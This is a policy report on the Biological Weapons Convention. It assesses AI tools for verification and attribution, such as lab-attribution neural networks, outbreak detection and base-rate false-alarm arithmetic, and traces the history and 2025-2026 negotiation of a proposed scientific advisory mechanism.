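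VERIBIO, a project at two universities in Hamburg, aims for a more direct check by monitoring industrial fermentation without revealing a company's confidential methods. An AI model analyses a bacterial strain's "fingerprint" during production and raises an alarm when it departs from the expected pattern, which could mean that someone has substituted a strain that makes a harmful agent. This addresses the problem of dual-use fermenters, but UNIDIR calls the research early-stage and reports no error rates. The method also requires the plant owner's consent, so it would not find secret plants.

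### Tracing an organism to its maker

After a suspicious outbreak, investigators would want to know whether somebody had engineered the organism and, if so, who. To answer either question, they would analyze its genetic sequence.

Software looks for signs of engineering by comparing a genetic sequence with known natural genomes and finding pieces that do not belong, such as genes from a distant species or short stretches that laboratories use to join DNA. IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, funded tools for this under a programme called FELIX. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers in the programme examined the virus's genome and found no sign of engineering. These tools could miss a biological weapon, because some editing methods leave no obvious trace and a state could also use an entirely natural pathogen.

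Attribution software goes further and ranks the laboratories most likely to have engineered a sequence. It relies on scientists' tendency to reuse favourite genetic parts and ways of assembling them. In 2018 Alec Nielsen and Christopher Voigt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a neural network on 42,364 engineered sequences from 2,230 laboratories. It identified the right laboratory 48 per cent of the time and put it in the top ten 70 per cent of the time. In a public competition two years later, the best entries identified the right laboratory about 80 per cent of the time on a similar collection and put it in their top ten about 95 per cent of the time.

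These are the strongest results for any of the uses described here, but the test was much easier than a real investigation. The sequences came from Addgene, a non-profit repository to which scientists voluntarily send plasmids (small rings of DNA) under their own names. A secret weapons laboratory would not submit its plasmids, and a model cannot identify a laboratory whose work was not in its training data. A careful attacker could also copy another group's habits to frame it. The software would be most useful for finding the source of material stolen from an open laboratory, or for ruling out some suspects.

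### Noticing an outbreak

Outbreak-detection systems scan news reports, clinic records or genetic data from sewage and alert users to unusual events in particular places. HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, flagged reports of pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December 2019, but rated their seriousness at only three out of five. About half an hour later, ProMED, a service run by human editors, sent out a more detailed warning.

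An early alert would help doctors whatever the cause of an outbreak, but it would not show that anyone had broken the Convention. In 1984 members of a religious group in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Health officials noticed the outbreak quickly but at first blamed poor hygiene among food handlers. It emerged that the contamination was deliberate only a year later, when the group collapsed. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sensibly treats detecting an outbreak and attributing it as separate tasks.

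### Why most alarms would be false

Almost all biological laboratories are lawful, so even a good classifier would mostly flag lawful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 lawful laboratories and ten that secretly work on weapons, and that the software catches 90 per cent of the weapons laboratories and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the lawful ones. It would then flag nine weapons laboratories and 500 lawful ones. Nobody knows the true figures.

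| Illustrative example | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lawful laboratories | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Secret weapons laboratories | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The software raises 509 alarms, of which 500 are false. The chance that a flagged laboratory is a weapons laboratory is 9 ÷ 509, or less than 2 per cent. Following up every alarm would take more than twice as many visits as the OPCW plans to make to industrial sites in 2026, and would still miss one weapons laboratory.

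Better software would help a good deal. If it wrongly flagged only 0.5 per cent of lawful laboratories, there would be 50 false alarms and 9 real ones, so about 15 per cent of alarms would be right. But repeating the scan every year would wrongly flag more laboratories over time. At the original false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, about 40 per cent of lawful laboratories would be flagged at least once in ten years if each year's errors were independent.

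The error rates in the example would also be hard to establish. To measure how often software misses a weapons laboratory, researchers need a reasonable number of known ones, and most confirmed cases date from the twentieth century. If no state were cheating, every alarm would be false, but the software's operators would have no sure way to know this.

### Data, access and a judge

Before any of this could serve as verification, states would have to agree on what data to share. UNIDIR describes a sensible way to start, which the research organisation VERTIC and King's College London adapted from nuclear safeguards. They mapped the steps from acquiring an agent to turning it into a weapon and listed what an outsider could observe at each step. They then assessed how well different measures would detect those signs, and found important gaps in the existing confidence-building measures. AI cannot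 fill such gaps if governments never report the relevant facts.

Access is the next difficulty. A suspicious image or purchase gives investigators a reason to visit, but they would still need permission to enter. Once inside, they might find only dual-use equipment. NTI identifies the difficulty of proving malicious intent as the treaty's critical weakness. Analysis by a model may show that a laboratory's work is unusual, but investigators need documents, witnesses and judgement to establish why the laboratory is doing it.

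Somebody must then decide what the evidence means, and rival governments must be willing to accept the decision. Nuclear arms control could often rely on simple physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of American inspectors who had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, and experts on both sides could check the reading. Fujimoto and Benz argue that methods for explaining what happens inside a neural network do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. They are writing about military AI, but the problem would be just as bad if the evidence against a Russian laboratory came from an American model.

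Supporters of AI reply that the software need not decide anything, which is a good answer to much of this. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) proposes that AI support human analysts, who would remain responsible for judging compliance. Georgetown Security Studies Review points to the speed and scale at which AI could process data while there are no inspectors. The illustrative numbers partly support these arguments. If analysts ran a second, independent check with the same error rates on the 509 flagged laboratories, they would be left with a manageable list of about 33, of which eight would be guilty.

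Real checks would rarely be so independent, because a large vaccine plant may look suspicious both from the air and in its purchase records. Even a short list is useful only if somebody can act on it discreetly. At present, an alarm would go to whichever government ran the software, and that government could ask for an explanation privately or make a public accusation. Without an impartial body to examine the evidence, AI could give states more material for disputes like the one Russia began in 2022.

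Fluegel thinks diplomats should worry less about the details of Trump's idea and use his interest while it lasts. The United States could supply AI tools to poorer countries for biomedical research and for preparing their declarations, which would also help it meet its obligations under Article X. This is a more realistic aim than automatic verification, and it would give more states experience with the technology. Those states would also need the means to examine the tools themselves, or they would have to take the supplier's word for the results. The proposed advisory mechanism could assess such tools, and the voluntary trial inspections in the October 2025 draft would let states measure the tools' error rates at sites whose contents are already known.

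## How has the Convention taken scientific advice, and what designs have been proposed?

States parties have considered new scientific developments at Review Conferences since 1980, but they have never had a body of experts to study such developments and advise them. Governments have been proposing one for more than forty years. They have argued mostly about whether it should include an expert from every country that wants to send one or be a small committee of specialists. Most recent proposals combine the two.

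### Papers for the Review Conferences

Article XII leaves Review Conferences to decide how to take new science into account. *Implications of Bioscience and Technology Advances for the BTWC* (McLeish, 2011) describes how states have done this. For the first conference, in 1980, diplomats asked the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, which keep the official copies of the treaty, to write a joint background paper. For most later conferences, any government could submit its own paper. From 2006, the conference secretariat compiled a single document, mainly from national contributions.

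Most of these papers listed discoveries under technical headings, with nothing to show which mattered most. Some described a country's own research, and some governments wrote only that they had nothing to report. The conferences do not seem to have set aside any time to discuss the papers. Attendees told McLeish's project that scientific advances came up only in debates on Article I, when delegates asked whether the ban still covered everything it should.

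This was not the best use of the time, since a ban on purposes covers new agents automatically. McLeish wanted states to also ask how new science affected national laws, international cooperation and the chances of verifying the treaty, which the ban itself does not settle. For example, cheaper DNA synthesis could weaken export controls without changing the meaning of Article I.

Biology can also change a lot in the five years between Review Conferences. Researchers published the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9 in June 2012, six months after a Review Conference closed. States did not make genome editing the special topic of an expert meeting until 2018.

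*Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021), a study for UNIDIR, traces proposals for scientific review back to 1980, when Argentina asked for a system of periodic evaluation. In 1986 the Soviet Union, with Hungary and East Germany, proposed a group of scientific experts to study developments relevant to compliance. At the time, the Soviet organization Biopreparat was secretly developing biological weapons. The European Union suggested a scientific panel in 2001, and twelve Latin American countries suggested a more flexible arrangement in 2006. None of these proposals succeeded.

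### From an agenda item to a two-day meeting

By 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, was telling states parties that they urgently needed a regular way to monitor biology. Several governments proposed designs at the 2011 Review Conference. India's *Proposal for structured and systematic review of science and technology developments* was the most modest. According to McLeish, India wanted to put science on the agenda of the annual meetings; Britain proposed a task group; Australia, Japan and New Zealand proposed a working group; and South Africa proposed a committee open to all states.

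The conference chose something close to India's idea. It made the review of science a standing agenda item at both the Meeting of Experts and the Meeting of States Parties every year from 2012 to 2015 (United Nations, 2012). The ten days of meetings each year also had to cover two other standing items, cooperation and national implementation.

Delegates now discussed science every year but seldom got usable advice from these discussions. In 2016 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, listed the faults, which Revill and colleagues summarise. States fixed the topics five years in advance. Non-specialists spoke too much and raised policy matters. Visiting scientists described their research but had trouble explaining what it meant for the treaty, and specific questions from governments went unanswered.

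The 2016 Review Conference agreed on little beyond holding annual meetings, although several governments had submitted detailed plans for a scientific body. In December 2017, states agreed on a new programme for 2018 to 2020 that included a two-day Meeting of Experts devoted to science each year.

The United Nations' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts* (2019) illustrates what these meetings produced. Ninety-six delegations met in Geneva that summer, heard technical presentations and three invited experts, and discussed topics including what might happen as AI and biotechnology converged. In the part of the report they adopted by consensus, the states listed who spoke on each of the four main agenda items and recorded that "various views were expressed" on each.

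The chair, a diplomat from Belarus, wrote a much more informative summary and attached it to the report, but the meeting noted that the summary "had no status". One delegation asked the meeting to recommend a scientific advisory committee. Some others objected to the procedure or the wording, so the request also went into the chair's summary. Delegates could have learned a good deal in those two days, but governments did not agree on any findings about the science.

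The summary shows that states agreed on more than the formal report suggests. They broadly supported a regular review, free of political influence, by a wide range of experts from different regions. A few states doubted that they needed a new body, or said that creating one should depend on progress elsewhere in the Convention.

### What negotiators cut in December 2022

States came close to creating an advisory body at the Ninth Review Conference. On the afternoon of 15 December 2022, with one day left, delegates received a draft that would have set up a Scientific Advisory Group. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *A revised draft final document and late-night consultations* (2022), the group would have combined an open body with a smaller "Scientific Reporting Committee", and the draft would also have added a science officer to the Implementation Support Unit.

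That evening delegates negotiated the scientific plan together with a similar plan for a group on cooperation. The cooperation plan stayed mostly intact, while the scientific one got shorter. Soon after eleven o'clock, a much smaller group of negotiators continued the talks. By the end of the next day both plans were gone, and only the two cautious promises to develop mechanisms remained. The Unit got one extra post instead of two, and CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) notes that the conference did not specify the new post's duties.

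In CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), Guthrie describes the conference's method as "consensus by deletion", combined with "consensus by deferral" to the new Working Group. Guthrie blames a very small proportion of delegations for preventing serious progress on cooperation and compliance. A dispute over access to technology also made progress harder. The Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* reports that Iran, Cuba and others complained that sanctions denied them vaccines and equipment in breach of Article X, while an American delegate said his side had been "rolling out the red carpet".

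In June 2024, eighteen months after the conference, the diplomats leading the talks on science circulated an informal paper that kept the basic design of an open body combined with smaller panels, according to CBW Events' *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024). Much of the work since then has gone into restoring the kind of detail that negotiators removed in 2022.

### Open, selected or both?

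Revill and colleagues worked out how each of the three basic designs might operate. In the first, governments would nominate 20 to 30 experts, who would meet twice a year and serve up to two three-year terms. Russia proposed a committee of 20 in 2016. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden proposed one of 21 in 2019, with seven members from each of the Convention's three regional groups. Members would work together for years and so come to understand the treaty and what diplomats need. But a group this size cannot cover all of biology as well as computing, and states without a member might pay less attention to the results.

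Under the open design, which the United States and Britain favoured in 2016, any state could send one or two experts to a week-long annual meeting. More countries would have a stake in the findings, and the scientists who attended could put their better knowledge of the Convention to use at home. But governments would choose who came. One person with experience of such bodies told the UNIDIR researchers that this is why large open meetings "can look like a political endeavour". Membership would also change from year to year, which would make it harder to develop advice.

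The hybrid would begin with an open meeting of experts. An official from the Implementation Support Unit would write a factual report on the meeting, and a committee of 20 would turn that report into short briefings and recommendations. States could also reverse the order and have a small group prepare for an open discussion.

| | Small selected committee | Open to all states | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
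| Expertise | Experienced but narrow, so it needs outside help | Broad but uneven, with frequent changes | Broad evidence, which a smaller team then weighs |
| Legitimacy | Weaker among states without a member | Strongest | Strong if the committee includes all regions |
| Independence | Depends on who appoints the members | Weakest, because governments pick who attends | Depends on how the committee is chosen |
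| Speed | Potentially the fastest | Slow, with one meeting a year | Slow if every question must pass through both stages |
| Estimated annual cost | $405,090, or $329,630 with one meeting | $319,030 | $399,873 |

The costs are UNIDIR's estimates from 2021. They differ less than one might expect, partly because each includes $188,580 for a full-time scientific officer, which is about half the total or more. The open design looks cheapest partly because its estimate includes travel for only 20 people, all from low- and middle-income countries, and assumes other governments would pay for their own experts. None of the estimates includes interpretation, which a large open meeting would probably need most.

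A cost of about $400,000 would equal roughly a fifth of the Convention's current budget, but many states would pay less than $100 a year. Cost is therefore a poor reason to choose one design over another, though it may still matter to governments that pay late.

The speed of scientific advice depends more on who can choose the experts' topics than on the number of experts. If only Review Conferences could choose, states might wait five years for advice on a new development. Several governments have suggested letting the annual Meeting of States Parties choose, which could shorten the wait. However, delegates to that meeting could not agree on their own programme of work in 2025, so they might also struggle to agree on topics for the experts. Revill and colleagues also consider letting the experts choose their own topics within limits set by states, which they think would be flexible but perhaps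 politically impossible.

A small committee that could call in specialists would probably be the best way to get good advice quickly. But every state party would have to consent to it, including those that believe on principle that all states should participate. The hybrid is somewhat slower and harder to organise, but it addresses their objection without requiring 189 experts to draft a report together.

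### What governments told UNIDIR

UNIDIR's researchers reviewed 20 scientific bodies outside the Convention, interviewed 19 people with experience of such work, and read past proposals. They also sent an anonymous questionnaire to all 183 states parties at the time. Forty-two replied: 17 from the Western group, 7 from the Eastern European group and 18 from the Non-Aligned Movement and other states. A few governments at first sent conflicting answers from different departments, so the researchers asked them for one national view.

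Thirty-nine of the 42 respondents called a review mechanism important or essential. This is encouraging, but fewer than a quarter of states answered, and interested states were probably the most likely to respond. According to the study, the results are not statistically representative. They are also more than five years old.

On membership, 23 governments preferred a limited number of participants and 12 preferred some form of open participation. Both the Western and the Non-Aligned groups were divided, so the disagreement was not simply between rich and poor countries. The groups differed much more over what the body should study. Sixteen of 17 respondents from the Non-Aligned group considered international cooperation an important or essential subject, compared with 7 of 16 Western respondents. Governments that doubted the case for a mechanism made the familiar objections that it was not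 justified without verification, or before states had an institution for Article X.

Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Thirty-seven of 40 governments considered geographical balance important or essential in choosing experts, but only 17 supported paying the travel costs of experts from poorer countries. Without that money, experts from richer countries would probably dominate an open body, whatever its rules. Almost all respondents wanted the mechanism to make recommendations, but the researchers point out that scientists may know little about the politics that determine whether a recommendation is practical.

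Governments agreed more on how to handle disputes between experts. Twenty-four of 40 wanted reports to include minority views, and only 16 supported voting. Russia's 2016 proposal also called for consensus, with dissent recorded if that failed. Governments that insist on a veto in diplomatic meetings may therefore be willing to let scientists disagree in writing.

### The chemical weapons board

Diplomats mention the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board more than any other model. It has 25 members, up from 20 when it began. The OPCW's director-general appoints them from governments' nominees for three-year terms, renewable once. The director-general sends the board questions and passes its answers to member states, and the board can also suggest subjects. A meeting costs about $45,000, according to Revill and colleagues, not counting the premises, which the OPCW provides free.

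When the board lacks the right knowledge, it can bring outsiders into a temporary working group, a small team that has a limited time to answer one technical question. One such group studied technologies for investigating chemical attacks. The board has also run workshops with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, and the workshop reports shaped its advice to two review conferences of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

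*Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025) gives an example of advice that changed what a government did. In 2016 the OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, asked its advisory board whether variants of a chemical on that treaty's control lists counted as the listed chemical. These variants either have some atoms replaced with heavier versions of the same element or have their atoms joined in the same order but arranged differently in space. The board advised that they should count, and Britain then updated the way it applied the treaty.

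The subject was obscure, but the advice was useful because officials had to decide whether a variant counted as a listed chemical, which companies and governments must declare. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such compulsory declarations. An equally clear finding about a modified toxin might help the officials who write national export controls, but the treaty would not oblige anyone to use it.

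The OPCW has also run a research challenge that invited outside experts to propose ways AI tools could help implement the treaty. Forman and colleagues list the challenge among the practical results of the board's advice. The board has since set up a temporary working group on AI. The challenge shows that an advisory board can lead to real projects when an organisation with staff and money supports it. It is weaker evidence of how well experts would assess the dangers of AI, because its purpose was to find helpful uses.

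The board has also had problems. A 2009 doctoral thesis by Katie Smallwood, cited by Revill and colleagues, found that some members had very close relationships with their national delegations. At one time diplomats treated the board as a "dumping ground" for awkward questions that were only nominally technical. In 2009 so many experienced members were due to leave at once that the director-general made an exception and extended five members' terms. A new body could stagger terms from the start, which would reduce this last problem.

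### What the climate bodies can teach

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known attempt to give every government a share in scientific advice without letting them write all of it. Governments nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists selects from the nominees. The authors assess published research in three working groups. Government delegates must then agree on every sentence of the summary, which makes it difficult for them to disown the findings later.

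The IPCC works slowly. Its sixth assessment cycle lasted from 2015 to 2023, and even its special report on 1.5°C of warming took nearly three years from request to publication. An AI model may be obsolete well before such a report is published. The IPCC can draw on thousands of published studies, while much of the evidence on biological weapons is secret and AI companies hold some of the rest.

The IPCC's way of expressing uncertainty would transfer more easily. IPCC authors attach an agreed level of confidence, such as "medium" or "high", to a finding. Forman and colleagues suggest something similar for the Convention, partly because diplomats might judge a dissenting opinion by the dissenter's nationality. A committee could explain why its members disagreed, and what evidence would resolve the disagreement, without naming anyone's country. Governments could probably guess the countries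 in some cases, but the report would at least draw their attention to the evidence.

The UN climate convention also has an open body, the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice. It is open to all the convention's parties, which take part through government representatives with relevant expertise. It meets twice a year and prepares decisions for the full conference, so it is closer to a negotiating forum than to a scientific panel.

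In December 2018, most members of the UN climate convention's scientific advisory body wanted to "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it, and the body reached no conclusion. All four belonged to the IPCC, which had approved the report's summary two months earlier. The dispute was embarrassing but could not change the report, which scientists had already finished and published. This is a strong argument for letting a separate committee complete its findings before diplomats discuss their response.

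### Advice without a director-general

Many of these bodies' working methods would suit the Convention, including staggered terms, temporary working groups, agreed levels of confidence, and declarations of outside interests. However, the chemical weapons board relies at almost every stage on a director-general, who appoints its members, asks it questions and replies to its reports, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no such official. Some delegations at the 2019 expert meeting warned against too simple a comparison between the two treaties.

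The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, addressed part of this problem in its 2025 recommendations, which Forman and colleagues wrote with eight experts from seven countries. The experts had talked twice with the diplomats leading the negotiations on science. They accepted the two-body structure then under discussion and focused on how to make it work. They wanted the members to include specialists in AI and robotics, social scientists, and people experienced in explaining research to officials. They also recommended that governments consider finding their nominees through an open call, and that the chair and vice-chairs be scientists.

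They also asked for freedom to take up new subjects at any time, since choosing topics every year or every five years might be too slow. The chair could return a badly framed question, and states would explain why they wanted the advice and later report how they had used it. The European Union's scientific advisers already agree on the scope of a question before they begin. Agreeing on scope first is probably the easiest practice to copy, and it could make a large difference for AI. Experts could do much more with a question about which laboratory steps current models help with, and how much training a person needs to benefit from that help, than with "Can AI help terrorists to make a virus?", which invites a political argument.

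The Council suggests that experts choose between subjects by scoring each from one to five on up to ten criteria, including urgency, maturity, potential for use in weapons, potential benefits and the feasibility of regulation. Scoring would make the choice more open, but the result would depend heavily on the weights, which the paper leaves for the mechanism to decide. If the experts simply added up the scores, a dangerous technology at an early stage could lose points both for being immature and because nobody yet knew how to regulate it, though these may be good reasons to study it sooner.

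The OPCW's director-general publishes a formal response to each of the board's reports and points out what matters for current negotiations. The Council suggests that a respected official from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs could do the same for the Convention. A written response would at least get the report noticed. But a UN official has no authority under this treaty to put advice into practice, and would have reason to be cautious about a finding that embarrassed a powerful government.

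Revill and colleagues suggest that the chairs of the Convention's annual meetings could act as intermediaries in choosing topics between conferences, with help from the Implementation Support Unit. Their interviewees thought good staff support was essential, and one called it "the soul of the mechanism". The Unit would need at least one scientist to provide this support properly. Of the 40 governments that answered UNIDIR's question about staff, 17 wanted a full-time post, the most popular option. The 2022 draft would have provided one.

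Appointments are harder to arrange without a director-general. According to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026), delegates discussed in February 2026 what should happen when a committee member could not continue. One option was for that person's government to send a replacement, which would make the expert look like a national representative. Many delegations preferred to let the mechanism's chair choose, but they had not settled how the chair would consult governments first. Guthrie observed that many delegates who spoke about the experts' independence clearly had no direct experience of scientific advice. He suggested that they ask colleagues at home what kind of advice had been useful.

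## How would the proposed advisory mechanism work?

The advisory mechanism would advise states parties on new science and technology. In its draft of 1 October 2025, the BWC Working Group gave it "advisory and consultative functions" but no "decision-making authority or rights on matters of policy". For example, its experts could report that a new technique had made a toxin much easier to produce and recommend tighter export controls, but governments would be free to ignore their advice.

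The October 2025 draft contains a decision for a conference to adopt, terms of reference and ten rules. Negotiators rewrote parts of it in February and August 2026. According to CBW Events, the version of 27 August 2026 (Rev.7) includes all the August changes. The basic structure has stayed the same since October 2025:

| | Review Group | Reporting Committee | Temporary working group |
|---|---|---|---|
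| Members | One expert from each state party that nominates one | Up to 25 experts | Up to 15 experts, including outsiders |
| Who chooses them | Each government | The Review Conference, from governments' nominees | The group's chair proposes names and states can object |
| Formal meetings | One a year, lasting four days | Two a year, lasting three days each | As the task requires |
| Product | A broad review of the topics | Findings and recommendations | Advice on one technical question |

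### From a topic to a report

Under the October 2025 draft, a Review Conference would choose broad themes, and the annual Meeting of States Parties could assign specific topics within them. States and the mechanism could also propose topics. If the theme were DNA synthesis, for example, the annual meeting might ask about benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it. The experts could consider benefits and dangers, and how governments were managing both.

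If the annual meeting assigned this topic in mid-December, the Review Group would meet within 90 days, by mid-March, and write a broad review. The Reporting Committee would then study the topic at its two meetings and write a report with findings and recommendations. The mechanism's chair would present both documents at the next annual meeting, so states would have an answer about a year after they asked.

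The committee's 25 members would have only six days of meetings a year to assess a field of research, and they would have to do most of the writing between meetings. On 18 August 2026 Russia proposed deleting a paragraph that also allowed the committee to meet online. South Korea objected that the paragraph was part of a compromise under which formal meetings would take place in person. Delegates kept one sentence allowing the committee to hold informal online meetings "as often as necessary", according to the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript. They also agreed that both standing bodies would hold their formal meetings in Geneva. The October draft would have let Review Group members join their annual meeting remotely, which would have suited governments with small travel budgets.

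The experts would meet in private. Most observers would need written permission from the mechanism's chair, but a state without an expert in the Review Group could send an observer with a week's notice. In February 2026, delegates also discussed requiring every observer to be a citizen of a state party. Australia noted that some observers would come from bodies such as the World Health Organization, and delegates questioned whether the Convention should dictate the nationality of another organisation's expert. CBW Events reported no answer to this question at that point.

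The rules on which topics the Review Group may discuss have become somewhat looser. Under the wording delegates considered on 18 August 2026, the group would discuss topics assigned by the Review Conference and "any additional topic approved by state parties". Delegates agreed on a version of this wording three days later. States have not yet settled who could approve a topic between Review Conferences, because some want to keep the annual meeting's powers to a minimum.

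A Review Conference might also fail to agree on a theme. Delegates asked in February whether the mechanism would then have to sit idle for five years. In a helpful precedent, the 2016 Review Conference could not agree on a programme of work and passed the task to the 2017 annual meeting, which completed it.

In February 2026 Guthrie, of CBW Events, criticised the "linear view" of scientific advice, common among newcomers, in which diplomats ask a question, experts answer it and policymakers act on the answer. Guthrie pointed out that in practice the way diplomats phrase a question can strongly influence the advice. Experts may also know something important that the diplomats did not know to ask about, and the process can easily fail if the experts cannot convey it.

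Guthrie's immediate worry was that strict rules about reports would make them less useful. Delegates were arguing about "substantive" and "factual" reports without clearly defining either. They seemed to use "substantive" for reports with conclusions and recommendations, and "factual" for summaries of the discussion and the differing views.

His criticism applies at least as much to how the mechanism would receive its questions. The October 2025 draft has no step at which diplomats and experts discuss a question before work begins. Members could add items within the mandate to their agendas, which would help a little. The mechanism's chair could also talk to the governments that wanted the advice, without states having to renegotiate the text.

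### Choosing the experts

Each government would choose its own expert for the Review Group. Under the October 2025 draft, nominees should have expertise in a relevant scientific or technical field, but nobody would check that they do, and they would automatically become members at the group's next meeting. The group's quality would therefore depend on how seriously 189 governments took the choice.

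The Reporting Committee would be more selective. Each government could nominate one or more people, and the Review Conference would appoint members after consultations, considering their publications, professional work and international experience. Candidates could come from universities, companies, or defence and military organisations. Under the draft, preference would go to people who already know both the science and how the Convention works. Members of both bodies would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments.

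The October draft is inconsistent about how long committee members would serve. One paragraph gives members of both standing bodies three-year terms, renewable once, while another leaves the committee's term blank. Review Conferences usually take place five years apart, so if only they could appoint members, three-year terms would end well before the next conference. In that case, negotiators would need either longer terms or another way to appoint members. A lottery would assign the first members terms of two or three years so that they would not all leave together.

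Appointing the first committee is also awkward. In February 2026 delegates increasingly favored a plan in which the mechanism's chair would consult states and draw up a list of members, which the Review Conference would adopt as a package. But the conference also has to create the mechanism, so there would be no chair to prepare the list beforehand. Many delegations want committee members to come from the Review Group, which would then have to exist before the committee could be appointed. Guthrie saw a strong case for a one-off arrangement.

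Negotiators have changed who would appoint the mechanism's bureau, which consists of a chair and two vice-chairs. In the October 2025 draft, the annual Meeting of States Parties would appoint them. In the wording that delegates discussed on 18 August 2026, the Review Group would appoint them each year from among its own members. Two days later, delegations agreed on most of that paragraph but left two phrases in brackets, one of them about consensus.

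This change is sensible because the annual meeting, which deadlocked in December 2025, might well have failed to appoint a chair. The choice of chair also matters because, under the October draft, the chair would preside over both bodies, prepare their agendas and present their work to governments. However, if the Review Group had to choose by consensus, a single government's nominee could block a candidate. The draft would at least keep the old bureau in office until states had appointed a new one.

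The procedure for replacing committee members has changed too. Under the October 2025 proposal, the president of the Review Conference would choose a replacement after consulting states. Under the arrangement delegates agreed on 21 August 2026, the Review Conference would approve a reserve list of up to ten experts. The Implementation Support Unit would tell states about a vacancy, and the states would meet informally to pick someone from the list. Pakistan's delegate, who led the small-group talks on the mechanism, said states could meet online to avoid the cost of a formal meeting.

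The United States wanted the paragraph to specify that replacements would come from the Review Group. Russia answered that they would come from the reserve list, which could include people outside the group. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate withdrew the amendment but said his side had understood that the reserve list would come from the Review Group and would have to recheck other parts of the text. The two governments have therefore agreed to a paragraph that they read differently. The October draft was similarly ambiguous. Its decision required committee members to come from the Review Group, but its terms of reference mentioned only governments' nominees.

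### Temporary groups and the silence procedure

Some questions would need specialists whom neither standing body had. Under the October 2025 draft, the Reporting Committee could recommend a temporary working group, which the mechanism's chair could then propose to states. The proposal would take effect unless a state objected in writing (a "silence procedure"). Once the group had enough money, its chair would propose members, whose names would go through the same procedure.

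Any state could therefore block a group at either of two stages, by objecting first to its subject or later to its experts. A silence procedure is still easier to get through than a meeting at which delegates must approve each decision, because a government has to object explicitly to block a group. Governments that have no opinion, or whose officials are slow to send instructions, do not delay the process.

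Members of a temporary group could come from outside the mechanism, but they would have to be citizens of states parties. An Israeli virologist, for example, could not be a member because Israel has not joined the Convention. The group's chair could invite other specialists to contribute to meetings, and the draft sets no nationality rule for them.

In February 2026 delegates disagreed about who should be able to create these groups. Some wanted to leave it to Review Conferences, which would make the groups almost useless for anything urgent. Others favoured the annual meeting or the silence procedure. Delegates agreed that convening a new group would require 60 days' notice, which the group's members could shorten. An earlier proposal had mentioned an "emergency meeting", but states would have had to argue about what counted as an emergency. On 20 August they agreed on the paragraph about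 creating the groups, under which they "may be established for a specific time".

### Money and staff

States parties would fund the mechanism mainly through assessed contributions, meaning each state's required share of the common budget. Under the October 2025 draft, these contributions would cover the meetings of both standing bodies, administrative support and the participation costs of Reporting Committee members. Delegates confirmed the funding for participation costs on 11 February 2026. They also agreed that temporary groups could use both assessed and voluntary contributions.

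The October draft contains no similar commitment to pay for experts to attend the Review Group. Unless donors helped, governments would have to pay for their own experts, which would favour rich countries. A temporary group that relied on voluntary funding could not start until it had the money, so donors would have some influence over which subjects it could study.

The same draft would add three full-time posts to the Implementation Support Unit for the mechanism. That number may change, because in February 2026 delegates agreed on a paragraph about enlarging the Unit but left the staff numbers blank. They could not know how many staff it would need until they had finished the rest of the document.

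The October draft gives no total cost for the mechanism. UNIDIR estimated in 2021 that a hybrid design with one scientific officer would cost about $400,000 a year. With three officers at the same rate, it would cost about $777,000, which is nearly 40 per cent of the Convention's current budget but only about one per cent of what the OPCW plans to spend in 2026. This estimate is rough. The cost could be lower because some of the posts might be more junior, or higher because UNIDIR did not include interpretation, which the October draft provides in six languages at meetings of both standing bodies.

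### Annual advice or advice every five years?

On 18 August 2026 delegates spent half an hour arguing about who should receive the Reporting Committee's reports, and when. The draft required an annual report "for consideration by the Review Conference", with the quoted words in brackets. The chair believed delegates had just accepted those words, but several said they had misunderstood what he was asking.

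The United Kingdom objected that a body meant to advise on emerging science would hold five annual reports for one conference, which its delegate said "seriously undermines the value of that scientific advice", according to the United Nations transcript. Panama pointed out that projects under the proposed cooperation mechanism would not have to wait five years for approval. Germany, Singapore and others also wanted yearly reporting, and the United States proposed sending the reports to the annual Meeting of States Parties.

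Russia replied that Article XII of the Convention makes Review Conferences responsible for considering new science. It also did not want to bring in the disputed powers of the annual meeting, and Cuba too rejected any mention of that meeting. Iran proposed instead that the Reporting Committee send a consolidated report to the Review Group in the year before a Review Conference. The Review Group would then write the advice for the conference.

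Russia's legal argument is weak. Article XII requires reviews of the Convention to take new science into account, but it does not stop governments from considering it in other years. States put science on the agenda of their annual meetings from 2012 to 2015 without amending the treaty. The objection to giving the annual meeting new powers is stronger because states disagree about what the meeting may do.

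The small group led by Pakistan found a compromise the next day. The Review Group would report to states parties every year, and the Review Conference would receive a compilation covering five years. Under the text, this reporting goes "through the Review Group consistent with its terms of reference". Delegates accepted all three paragraphs involved.

The group reached this compromise a day after making no progress on the question. It gives the British side the annual advice it wanted and preserves the Review Conference's formal role, which mattered to Russia. It also gives the larger body a place in the process, as Iran wanted, and avoids naming the annual meeting.

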